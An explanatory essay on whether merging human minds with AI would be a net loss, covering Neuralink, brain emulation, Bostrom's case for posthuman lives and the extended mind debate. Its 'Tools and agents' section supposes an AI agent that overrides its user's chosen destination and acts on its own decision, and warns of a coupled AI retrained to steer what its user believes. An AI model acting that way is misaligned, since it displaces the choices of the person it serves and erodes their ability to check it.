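# Merging human minds with AI: whether it would be a net loss, and why self-enhancement is said to be the point

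## What merging with AI means, and what would make it a net loss

Merging with AI means coupling a human mind to artificial intelligence so closely that the two work as one thinker. The connection could be a device outside the body, an implant, or artificial parts that replace brain tissue. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), describes advocates' hopes that merging would keep AI from making people obsolete at work, and that it would open a path to immortality and to superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond any human's. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has given avoiding obsolescence as a reason to merge. Other advocates want the greater mind for its own sake, and for them self-enhancement is the whole point. Critics reply that people who merged would end up worse off or would no longer exist.

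Much of the disagreement comes from two vague terms, "merge" and "worse off". "Merge" could in some sense describe both asking a chatbot for a recipe and having your mind run on a computer, but almost nobody who objects to the second objects to the first.

### Four degrees of coupling

In the loosest coupling, a person consults the AI. A student pastes a proof into a chat window, asks where it fails, reads the answer and decides whether to believe it. The AI contributes only when the student asks, and all information passes through the student's eyes and fingers. Hundreds of millions of people use AI this way in 2026.

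A constant outside assistant would follow its user through the day and offer help without waiting for a question. For example, glasses could recognise an approaching colleague and display her name and the subject of their last conversation before the wearer noticed forgetting either. Meta and other firms already sell glasses with a camera, microphones and a built-in assistant, but the wearer mostly still has to call on the assistant, so in late 2026 this kind of coupling exists only in an early and patchy form.

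An implant moves the connection inside the skull. Such a device, called a brain-computer interface, reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and software turns the signals there into cursor movements. Arbaugh can use the implant to play chess, but he works out each move with his own neurons, so *The Merge*, Vance's profile of him for Life magazine, overstates the case when it describes this as having AI "fused right into his brain". Neuralink has also let one participant give orders through his implant to Grok, the AI of Musk's company xAI, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). This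 is still a form of consultation, with the implant in place of a keyboard, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures on how accurately it works.

As of late 2026, implants that read from the brain exist as experimental devices. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell the device. The company says it has a little over 30 participants so far. Implants that write to the brain are older. For decades, surgeons have implanted electrodes that send current into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. None of these devices delivers an AI's reasoning to its owner.

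These degrees measure how close the machinery is to the neurons, not how much of the thinking the AI does. A programmer who leaves most design decisions to an assistant on a screen may share more of their thinking with an AI than Arbaugh does. Surgery is therefore not enough for a merger, and it may not be necessary.

The most extreme form of merging is replacement, in which artificial parts take over the work of brain parts, possibly a few at a time, until a computer runs the whole mind. A full computer copy is called whole brain emulation, or uploading. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's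 diary. It could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none, so anyone who hopes to live on in a computer needs at least an emulation.

Nobody has uploaded a human brain, and the best-known attempt at uploading concerns a fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one, showing a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what scientists have measured from what they have assumed. The measured part is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points. The map published in 2024 covers 139,255 neurons and about 50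 million synapses, the contacts between them. To turn the map into a working model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constant, because nobody can measure these cell by cell, and set the strength of each connection from the number of contacts. Even so, when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and refuted others.

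A larger map followed in September 2026, with more than 166,000 neurons according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026), and programmers soon used it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of them lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and in some, a flexible program trained on top of the map made the map irrelevant.

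Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. The raw images of a whole brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, and neuroscientists do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation would need. The mapping also requires a dead brain cut into very thin slices, so it could at best yield a copy. Gradual replacement in a living person is also untested, since no surgeon has replaced a thinking part of a human brain with a computer.

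### Worse for whom, and worse than what

Calling merger "net negative" means that it would be worse on balance for some group of people than some alternative, so the claim is incomplete until the speaker names both. The group could be the people who merge, the people who don't, or humanity as a whole. The alternative could be a world without advanced AI, a world where advanced AI stays separate from human minds, or a world where people enhance themselves by other means, such as drugs or genetic changes. These combinations give at least nine questions, and a person may sensibly answer yes to some and no to others.

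Whether merging with AI is a net loss depends on the alternative. Suppose a translator is considering an implant that would let her work jointly with an AI, and that we could score how well her life goes out of 100 (the numbers here are invented). Without advanced AI, she scores 70 because she has work that she does well and enjoys. If separate AI systems translate everything, she loses her clients and falls to 45. If she merges, she gets clients back, but she pays a company every month for part of her mind and can no longer tell which sentences are hers, so she scores 60. That is 10 points worse than in a world without advanced AI, but 15 points better than in a world of separate AI. If a memory drug could keep her in business at 65 with no company involved, the same implant would be a loss compared with the drug.

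Her colleague, who refuses the implant, had kept a few clients who wanted a person to do the work. The merged translator takes them. Judging whether merging is a net loss for humanity would mean weighing his loss against what she gains compared with separate AI.

The best-known advocates compare merger with different alternatives. Musk assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks how people will fare beside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, compares greatly enhanced lives with the lives people lead now. A critic who thinks merger would destroy much of what is good in human life could therefore be right against Bostrom, even if Musk is right that staying separate would be worse. The useful comparison also depends on who is choosing. Comparing merger with a world without advanced AI may be useful to governments acting together, but not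 to an individual translator, who cannot choose such a world.

### The terms of the argument

Enhancement is an intervention that raises a capacity rather than curing an illness. Arbaugh's implant counts as treatment because it restores some of what he lost in an accident. Trials of such devices can show whether the surgery is safe and whether the signals are good enough to use, but little about what gaining a new mental power would be like for a healthy person.

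Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He names three such capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. A 170-year-old in full vigour with an ordinary mind would therefore be posthuman even without AI, while someone who merged with a modest AI might gain too little to qualify. Bostrom's case for posthuman lives supports merger only if merger would raise one of these capacities that far in the person, rather than place a very capable machine beside an unchanged person.

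He compares modes of being, by which he means sets of capacities and other general conditions of a life. A mode of being can be good and still turn out badly for a particular person, just as having money is good even though thieves sometimes kill people for it.

Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Bostrom imagines someone in the early stages of enhancement who takes great joy in hearing layers of structure in music that she used to miss. She would enjoy them just as much if everyone else could hear them too. The benefit of a positional good depends on having more of it than others do. A memory implant gives a job candidate an edge, but if every candidate gets one, the ranking returns to where it was and they have all undergone brain surgery without gaining an advantage. Many gains from intelligence bring both kinds of benefit, since a better memory helps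 a person outdo rivals and understand a long novel. The argument that people must merge to keep up relies on positional benefits, while the claim that greater minds would have better lives depends on intrinsic ones.

An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct fit what the people it serves want. Users of a separate AI can compare what they asked for with what they got, but this is harder when the AI is closely coupled to the user. Bradford Smith's case is a mild example. He is a Neuralink participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and he has used Grok to help draft his replies. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* notes that this can blur the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests.

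### Five levels of objection

Bostrom sorts the objections to becoming posthuman into five levels, which he numbers from 0:

- Level 0: it cannot be done. Posthumans are, and will remain, impossible or infeasible to create.
- Level 1: it is too difficult or too costly. The attempt would carry medical risks, distract people psychologically, or draw money and effort away from more important things.
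- Level 2: it would be too bad for society. Examples are inequality, discrimination, and conflict between humans and posthumans.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives. This is a claim about value, and it could hold even if the technology were safe and cheap.
- Level 4: we could not benefit. Posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, and it would still be bad for us, as the particular beings we are, to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

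His paper defends only against the last two. He sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and social consequences, though he grants that they affect what we have most reason to do. His two theses are also more modest than the paper's title. They are that some possible posthuman modes of being would be very good, and that for most people now alive, there is some posthuman mode of being that it could be good for them to enter. A reader could accept both and still expect every merger a company is likely to sell to leave its customers worse off.

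### Six positions

Advocates and critics of merger each have three main arguments. Some advocates hold that people have always extended their minds with tools such as writing, and that joining with AI continues the practice. Others argue that greater minds could enjoy goods that our present minds are too limited to appreciate. Musk argues that merging might protect people from AI by keeping them capable enough to matter beside it. Some critics believe that radical enhancement, which takes a capacity far beyond anything humans have had, would deprive people of goods that depend on a human way of life. Schneider worries that merging could end the person, so that somebody else would enjoy the new powers. The third objection is that a company, a government or the AI itself might come to direct what the merged mind wants and does.

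## The case that humans have always extended themselves with tools

The first case for merger presents it as the next stage of something people have done for thousands of years. It has four steps:

1. Writing, calculators and computers already do part of our thinking.
2. We count these tools as gains.
3. A closer link to AI would differ from them only in degree.
4. So we should presume that a closer link would be a gain too.

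In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that phones, computers and watches already "form a tertiary layer on your cognition". In a fuller statement on organism.earth, he argues that a person with a phone can look up nearly any fact, do any sum and keep perfect records, so "You're already a cyborg", part organism and part machine.

The philosopher Andy Clark had argued much the same in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), but without Musk's interest in surgery. A First Things review, also titled *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, quotes his claim that the human mind has not stayed inside the "biological skinbag" since people first spoke. In an earlier Edge essay, *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark notes that he has no implants or pacemaker and doesn't even wear glasses, but says he is turning into a cyborg. According to IEET's *Andy Clark on Extended Mind and the Future of Intelligence*,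 Clark also argues in the book that adaptable brains and better-fitting tools make ever closer mergers possible, and that such mergers are entirely natural. Being natural doesn't make these mergers good, since forgetting is natural too.

The conclusion is only a presumption that puts the burden of proof on critics. They can meet it by showing that AI differs from earlier tools in a way that affects whether people benefit.

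### Otto's notebook

Clark and David Chalmers (1998) give the strongest defence of the first step in *The Extended Mind*. They argue that things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind, a view philosophers now call the extended mind thesis.

Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. The paper cites research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a player takes about a second to turn a shape in her imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including 0.2 seconds to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They ask why, if the implant's turning of the shape counts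 as thinking, the button's doesn't, since the computation is the same and only its location differs.

"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, proposes the parity principle, which holds that when part of the world carries out a process we would readily call thinking if it happened in someone's head, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers next extend their argument from processes to beliefs, and the philosopher Brie Gertler considers this the more contentious half. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even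 before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook guides his actions as memory guides hers.

An obvious reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later answer to critics, Clark asks why nobody describes Inga the same way, as believing only that the address is in her memory. She uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto is just as used to his notebook.

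The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it meets four conditions. Otto has it with him constantly and rarely acts without consulting it. He can find the information easily, and he believes it without checking. Finally, he wrote each piece of information down because he had already accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary, since people may also pick up beliefs without noticing.

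Clark and Chalmers do not list a fast connection among their criteria. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain. Lucy recalls the address less efficiently, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

Clark applies the first three conditions and counts Otto's notebook and the Tetris implant as parts of a mind. He excludes a book on a shelf at home, and he also excludes Google on a phone, because users don't automatically believe what they find there. On this account, a chatbot becomes part of a student's mind if she believes whatever it tells her, but not if she checks each line of its proofs. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to merge with an AI that makes mistakes, because careful users would merge less.

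The thesis also leaves open whether an extension is a gain. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto, whose notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is. He once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he goes to the wrong street.

### Whether a coupled tool is part of the mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a mind because it is causally connected to one. They open by joking that if asked why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that drive a muscle are closely connected to it without being part of it, and Otto's notebook could likewise be something his mind uses rather than part of his mind.

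Adams and Aizawa argue that showing the notebook is part of his mind would require knowing what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve states that have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks have meaning only because people have agreed on it. It must also work through certain kinds of causal process, which as far as anyone knows occur in brains and not in tools. For instance, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, but a notebook stores every item equally well. Adams and Aizawa accept that extended minds are possible but deny that humans have them.

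Clark replies that what matters is the role information plays, however a system stores it. He gives the example of Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back when needed. Nobody, he argues, would refuse to call that memory, even though printed words get their meaning from convention. He agrees that a notebook does no thinking on its own, but says the same is true of a single neuron. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a direct answer to Adams and Aizawa, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding, but also finds a couple of real disagreements.

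The pencil joke fails as an objection because the parity argument doesn't imply that everything connected to a thinker can think. But Clark's reply relies on a loose standard for playing the same role. He asks only that the person typically trust the information and that the information guide reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. He admits that he has no further argument for people whose intuitions differ.

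Some of the opposing evidence is out of date. Adams and Aizawa claim that devices process information differently from brains, and as support they list things that consumer electronics could not do, such as handling language and recognising faces in varied conditions. Phones can now do both. They may well use processes unlike the brain's, but critics now have to show this by examining those processes, because they can no longer infer it from what the devices fail to do.

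The argument for merger could survive even if writing is only something that minds use, because its first step could be just that tools help us think. The objection is a bigger problem for the idea of merger itself. Adams and Aizawa judge whether something is part of a mind by the kind of process it carries out, so on their view moving an AI inside the skull would not be enough to make it part of anyone's mind.

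### What writing cost

The second step, that these tools were gains, has had critics since antiquity. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus and promises that writing will make people wiser and improve their memory. Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of what his own invention will do. He predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will have only reminders in its place. They will also read a great deal without a teacher, and so seem to know things that they don't. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

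Thamus was probably right that people would lose a skill. Few literate people can recite a long epic, and few phone owners know more than a handful of numbers by heart. Researchers now look for similar losses in people who lean on AI.

Plato's objection that writing weakens memory survives because he wrote it down. Writing also made possible things that even a trained memory could not, such as a legal code that thousands of strangers can consult or a 200-page mathematical proof. Readers lost some of their power of recall in exchange, but most would refuse to give up writing to get it back.

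Otto's case is a more direct answer to King Thamus, who separates remembering from being reminded. Clark and Chalmers hold that there is no deep difference for someone like Otto, who remembers by reading his notebook. They accept that losing the notebook would then be something like a brain injury, and suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Otto can at least keep a spare copy, but if his memory ran on a company's servers, he could lose it because a payment failed.

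The complaint about seeming wise applies more strongly to AI than to books. A reader has to follow the proof in a geometry textbook before she can adapt it to a new problem, but a student can hand in an AI's proof without following any of it. Socrates' own complaint no longer holds, because an AI will answer questions about a difficult passage for as long as a student keeps asking. The same system can therefore make one student more capable and another less, depending on which parts of the work each stops doing.

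The examples used in this argument also tend to be tools that turned out well. Supporters don't cite slot machines or endless video feeds as reasons to connect people more closely with machines, though these also connect closely to human attention.

### Tools that people can put down

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws the opposite lesson from the history of tools. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that in thousands of years people have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could put a sword in somebody's arm, but he thinks it would be a terrible idea, and that having a calculator in your head would not be much better than holding one. He argues that really merging with AI would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours.

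Alexander uses "merge" for tools that become part of the body, while Clark uses it for tools that become part of a person's thinking, which he believes can happen without surgery. James Madison University's *Dr. Andy Clark* (2015), an account of a lecture, reports his view that the deepest mergers of biology and technology may not be the most obvious ones. Alexander and Clark could both be right if people readily make tools part of their thinking but keep them out of their bodies.

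Alexander's rule has exceptions. Many deaf people have cochlear implants, which send signals to the hearing nerve, and many heart patients have pacemakers. But these devices make up for a function that has failed, and they do it better than anything the patient could carry. Healthy people seldom accept surgery for a tool that would fit in a pocket, and they have good reasons. They can put a carried tool down, lend it or replace it with a newer model. A phone implanted in 2016 would be outdated by now, and replacing it would require more surgery.

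Healthy people have hardly ever extended themselves with implants, so the history of tools gives little support for doing so. But most past tools would have worked no better if connected to neurons, so this history doesn't rule out good reasons to want an AI implant in the future.

The parity principle strengthens Alexander's point. If location doesn't affect whether something is part of a mind, a phone that is already part of its owner's mind would not become more so by being moved inside her skull. To justify the surgery, an implant would have to do something the phone can't. The Tetris figures show how small that benefit may be. Turning a shape with the button instead of in imagination saves a player about 0.7 seconds. An implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer could save at most another 0.2 seconds, the time it takes to select the button, and choosing to use the implant would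 take up some of that.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, makes a similar point about AI. Most proposals for merging come down to faster interaction, and a person at a keyboard can probably do everything with a computer that a person with an implant could.

Greater speed might still be worth having. A fifth of a second matters in Tetris, and it would matter more to someone who exchanged thousands of messages an hour with an AI. An implant can also help people who cannot use their hands, as Arbaugh's does, and a future one could transmit things that people struggle to put into words. But each of these benefits needs its own evidence. Musk's remark that phone users are already cyborgs is not evidence for any of them, and it weakens the case for his implant because it implies that people can become cyborgs without surgery.

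### Tools and agents

The argument is weakest at its third step, which claims that AI differs from earlier tools only in degree. A notebook has no aims and does not choose what its owner will conclude. Otto's notebook, for example, contains "53rd Street" because he wrote it there.

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses how to pursue it. He asks it to get him to the exhibition. The agent finds that the museum is crowded, predicts that he would prefer a smaller gallery nearby, buys him a ticket and directs him there. Otto may have a lovely afternoon, but he is carrying out the agent's decision.

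Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether Otto must have accepted information earlier for it to count as his belief, and that condition captures this difference. Otto accepted the museum's address before he wrote it in his notebook, but he first sees an AI's new conclusion when the AI produces it. If he always has the AI with him, can consult it easily and believes it without checking, it meets every other condition as well as the notebook did. Dropping the requirement of earlier acceptance makes little difference when Otto writes every entry himself, but with an AI it would let his beliefs include whatever the AI had just produced.

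In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended cognition" for cases between creating something under one's own direction and extending one's thinking through an outside process. A novelist might accept an AI's ending for one sentence, then for the next, and finish with a paragraph she neither planned nor looked up. It would be hard to say how much of the paragraph was her idea.

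Clark and Chalmers accept that other people could be part of a person's mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife Nell to recognise people for him at crowded tournaments. A secretary or an accountant might play the same role. All these people have aims of their own, so an AI agent with aims could also be part of someone's mind.

Writing and calculators have no aims, but an AI agent does, so the history of relying on other people is better evidence of whether people gain from relying on one. That history is mixed, since some accountants save their clients a great deal of money and others steal from them. A sensible client asks who else pays the accountant and whether anyone checks the books.

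One reply is that the mind already contains parts that pull in different directions. niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban, who explains an idea of Musk's by comparing a disagreement with a built-in AI to an argument with yourself. When you want to work and also want to put it off, both wishes feel like yours, even though one comes largely from the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and appetite.

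Clark gives this some support in his reply to Keith Butler, who had objected that the brain always has the final say and a notebook never does. Clark answers that many parts of the brain don't have the final say either. If only the parts in charge counted as the mind, it might shrink to the frontal lobes, or to nothing if no single part is in charge.

But niplav points out that the limbic system is not an optimiser that is more intelligent than the rest of the brain and has different goals. Clark discusses an argument by the philosopher Kim Sterelny that helps explain why this matters. The parts of a body evolved together, and natural selection favoured reliable signals between them. Signals from outside come partly from other agents who may benefit from deceiving us, so we have reason to check what we perceive in ways we don't check what we remember.

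Clark accepts that outside information can be manipulated, but answers that we trust much of it anyway, which is why stage magicians succeed. If Otto doesn't worry that tricksters are adding entries to his notebook, perhaps that is because it is already secure enough. If he found signs of tampering and grew wary, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

This is a fair answer for a notebook in his pocket, since Otto would probably notice somebody else's handwriting. But he has no comparable way to notice that a company has retrained his AI to favour certain galleries, so his lack of worry would be poor evidence that it was safe to trust.

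Clark also assumed that the human would stay at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the organism remains the "core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind, then considers the reverse, in which a machine extends its processing by drawing on people. An agent that did most of the planning and asked its user only for an occasional preference would be close to this, with the user serving the agent much as the notebook serves Otto.

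The difference between tools and agents is one of degree. A satellite navigation system chooses a route, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the advice. The presumption that a system benefits its user weakens as the system chooses more and the user checks less. The history of writing is reasonable evidence that glasses that display a colleague's name on request would be beneficial, but separate evidence would be needed to show the same of an agent that decides what its owner believes and does.

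## The case that greater minds could enjoy goods we cannot yet appreciate

Some goods may be out of reach for every unenhanced human mind, as novels are for chimpanzees. Bostrom bases his case for becoming posthuman on this possibility, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a notebook. He writes about enhancement in general, and merging with AI would be only one way to achieve it.

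### From Muzak to Mozart and beyond

Bostrom asks his readers to imagine changing in two stages. In the first, they gain only abilities that some people already have. They concentrate more easily, recall names when they need them, and notice how many of their beliefs they have never checked against the evidence. They hear structure in music that they used to miss. They still find gossip magazines amusing, but they get more out of Proust. Someone who used to watch four hours of television a day now plays the saxophone in a jazz band.

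Much later, the same person celebrates her 170th birthday. She listens to music that surpasses Mozart as far as Mozart surpasses the bad background music played in shops. She and her friends speak a descendant of English that can express thoughts and feelings no unenhanced person could have. They play a game that combines art, dance, humour and faculties that don't exist yet, and she enjoys it more than anything she did in her first hundred years.

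The early stage is the most persuasive part of the case, because many readers have experienced a small version of it. In a fugue, several voices take up the same tune one after another. After a course on fugues, a listener may find that a piece she used to hear as a blur is made of four interwoven melodies. She can say with some authority that she was missing something, because the notes haven't changed. Bostrom suggests that even the best human listeners may be missing something.

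Nobody can describe the later music, and Bostrom doesn't try. He says that if posthuman life includes experiences we cannot have, we should expect to imagine it badly, as children find it hard to see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses posthuman life because they can't picture it. But the comparison with Mozart is still a guess about how much better music could get, and it needs support. Bostrom looks for that support in what people already seek, what the most gifted people want, and the number of possible lives.

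### What people already seek

Bostrom thinks his view is less radical than it sounds, because people already put great effort into improving their minds. The United States devoted 5.7% of its GDP to public spending on education in 2003, and schools try to teach reasoning and study skills as well as facts. People drink coffee to stay alert and regret a bad night's sleep when it slows their thinking. He doubts that anyone would seriously object to appreciating music more deeply. In his view, those who deny that greater capacities are worth having need to justify their position, since it would require them to reject many things that almost everyone approves of.

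These habits show that people want sharper minds, but not always why. A student may value a degree mainly because it puts her ahead of other applicants, and a coffee drinker may only want to finish a report by five o'clock.

Bostrom himself raises another difficulty. Everyone might want to be slightly cleverer without anyone wanting to be vastly cleverer, just as a runner can want to take ten minutes off her marathon time without wanting to move like a motorcycle. He answers by considering people who already have far more of a capacity than most.

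### What the most gifted people want

Bostrom's impression is that talented people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else, and usually more so. People with a gift for music, for example, tend to spend more time developing their musical ability than people with no ear for it. Musical ability doesn't seem to lose its appeal as people gain more of it, unlike money, where an extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He acknowledges that this rests on anecdotes and personal observation.

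Talented people may simply have more external rewards to gain from their gifts. A small improvement can make an excellent violinist famous but bring an average player nothing. To set such rewards aside, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He guesses that the most gifted would still work at least as hard at their gifts as the others would. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

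He then treats gifted people as better judges than the rest of us of the value of their capacities and of any further gain. He argues that it would be strange if every gain up to the human maximum were rewarding in itself but no gain beyond it were.

Bostrom calls a version of this reasoning "Millian", after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill defended the view that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, which critics had called a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill's predecessor Jeremy Bentham had compared pleasures by their quantity, such as their intensity and duration. Mill answered the critics that pleasures also differ in quality. As a test, he proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to.

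Mill argued that only people who know two pleasures and can enjoy both are competent to judge between them, and that the majority decides when these judges disagree. He believed that such judges clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brings more discontent. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

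Mill answers the objection that many people love poetry at 20 but have sunk into idleness by 50. He says they lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they settled for the lower one, so they no longer qualify as judges. By the same rule, a posthuman could judge her new music against Mozart only if she could still enjoy Mozart. Bostrom expects that she could, since people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music may still delight in folk songs and birdsong.

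Mill's test is hard to apply here because no competent judges of posthuman life exist. A great violinist remembers being a beginner, so she can compare the two and report that improving was worth it. But she has never had a capacity beyond the human range, so her wish to improve further is a hope about something she hasn't tried. The argument has to extend a trend beyond what anyone has observed.

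Bostrom isn't entirely consistent about the trend either. In a footnote, he says it would be hard to determine whether the value of each further gain rises, falls or stays the same as capacities grow. A few pages later, he writes that it appears to rise for many mental faculties. His evidence supports only the first claim. If each gain were worth less than the last, posthuman lives could still be better than ours, but perhaps not by enough to justify much risk.

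In another footnote, he identifies a bias in the testimony. People may become highly skilled because they wanted the skill unusually badly to begin with, in which case their appetite for more would reflect that original inclination rather than special knowledge of the skill's worth. For example, asking only grandmasters whether chess deserves a lifetime of study leaves out the people who gave it up early because they thought it didn't.

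The argument from better judges works best for long life, because a 90-year-old has also been 40 and can compare the two ages. Bostrom cites a study that asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up for excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and the patients would give up significantly less than the people answering on their behalf assumed. He also notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have it find their lives worth living.

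These findings show that outsiders can badly misjudge a life they haven't lived. But a life can be well worth living without being better than the one before it. Nobody concludes from the research on paraplegia that healthy people would benefit from losing the use of their legs. Similarly, if a posthuman reported that she was glad to be alive, we couldn't conclude that she had been right to change. She would need to compare her new life with her old one.

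Mill also warns that greater minds may not be more content, because a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely. On his account, a posthuman could be less content than we are and still have the better life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a doubt this raised for the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If one pleasure is better than another without containing more pleasure, something besides pleasure seems to make it better. Bostrom avoids the problem by not committing to any theory of what makes a life good.

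Bostrom claims only that greater capacities could make lives much better, so he does not need the strongest reading of Mill. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, calls this disputed reading the Lexical Interpretation. It holds that any amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of a lower one. If posthuman music were a higher pleasure in this sense, one bar of it would be worth more than a lifetime of Mozart.

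### The larger space of possible lives

Bostrom's remaining argument, which doesn't rely on testimony, compares all the modes of being open to someone with human capacities with all those open to someone with posthuman capacities. The posthuman set is vastly larger because it includes longer lives, more thoughts, more musical structures and more kinds of emotion. He asks why anyone should suppose that the human set already contains all the best lives.

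Bostrom (2003) argues in *Transhumanist Values* that just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or the subtleties of human relationships, we may be unable to grasp what matters to posthumans. Nobody can visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. These feats are logically possible, but we lack the brainpower for them. Bostrom suggests that this limit might also explain why philosophers have failed to settle so many of their oldest questions.

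Bostrom illustrates the argument with a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage comes down from the mountain and reports that he saw plains, lakes, forests and the sea from the ridge. The tribe hasn't explored any of it, but Bostrom thinks they could reasonably suppose that so much land contains resources of great value.

The villagers are better placed than we are because their sage has seen the lakes, whereas nobody has seen a posthuman life. They would also still be the same people after crossing the ridge, with the same uses for water and timber. Human pleasures and capacities developed together, so the small human region may contain an unusually large share of the lives that suit us. The larger region beyond it may be of little use to us as we are. We could use more of it if we gained new capacities, but whether that would be good for us depends on more than the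 region's size.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of possible lives can establish by itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each possible life has a value between 0 and 1, set independently at random, with every value in that range equally likely. The probability that all of *n* lives fall below some value *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the best of them has an expected value of *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.9 for 9 lives and 0.99 for 99.

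Suppose 9 of these lives are open to humans and enhancement adds another 90. If nothing makes human lives special, the chance that the best of the 99 is one of the new ones is 90 in 99, or about 91%. Bostrom's question about the human collection is therefore a serious one, because the best life is unlikely to be among the few we can already live.

But someone who enters one of the 99 lives at random should still expect a value of 0.5, the same as with 9 lives. The expected value of the worst life also falls, from 0.1 with 9 lives to 0.01 with 99. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. A larger space therefore supports the claim that better lives exist, but not that we would end up living one.

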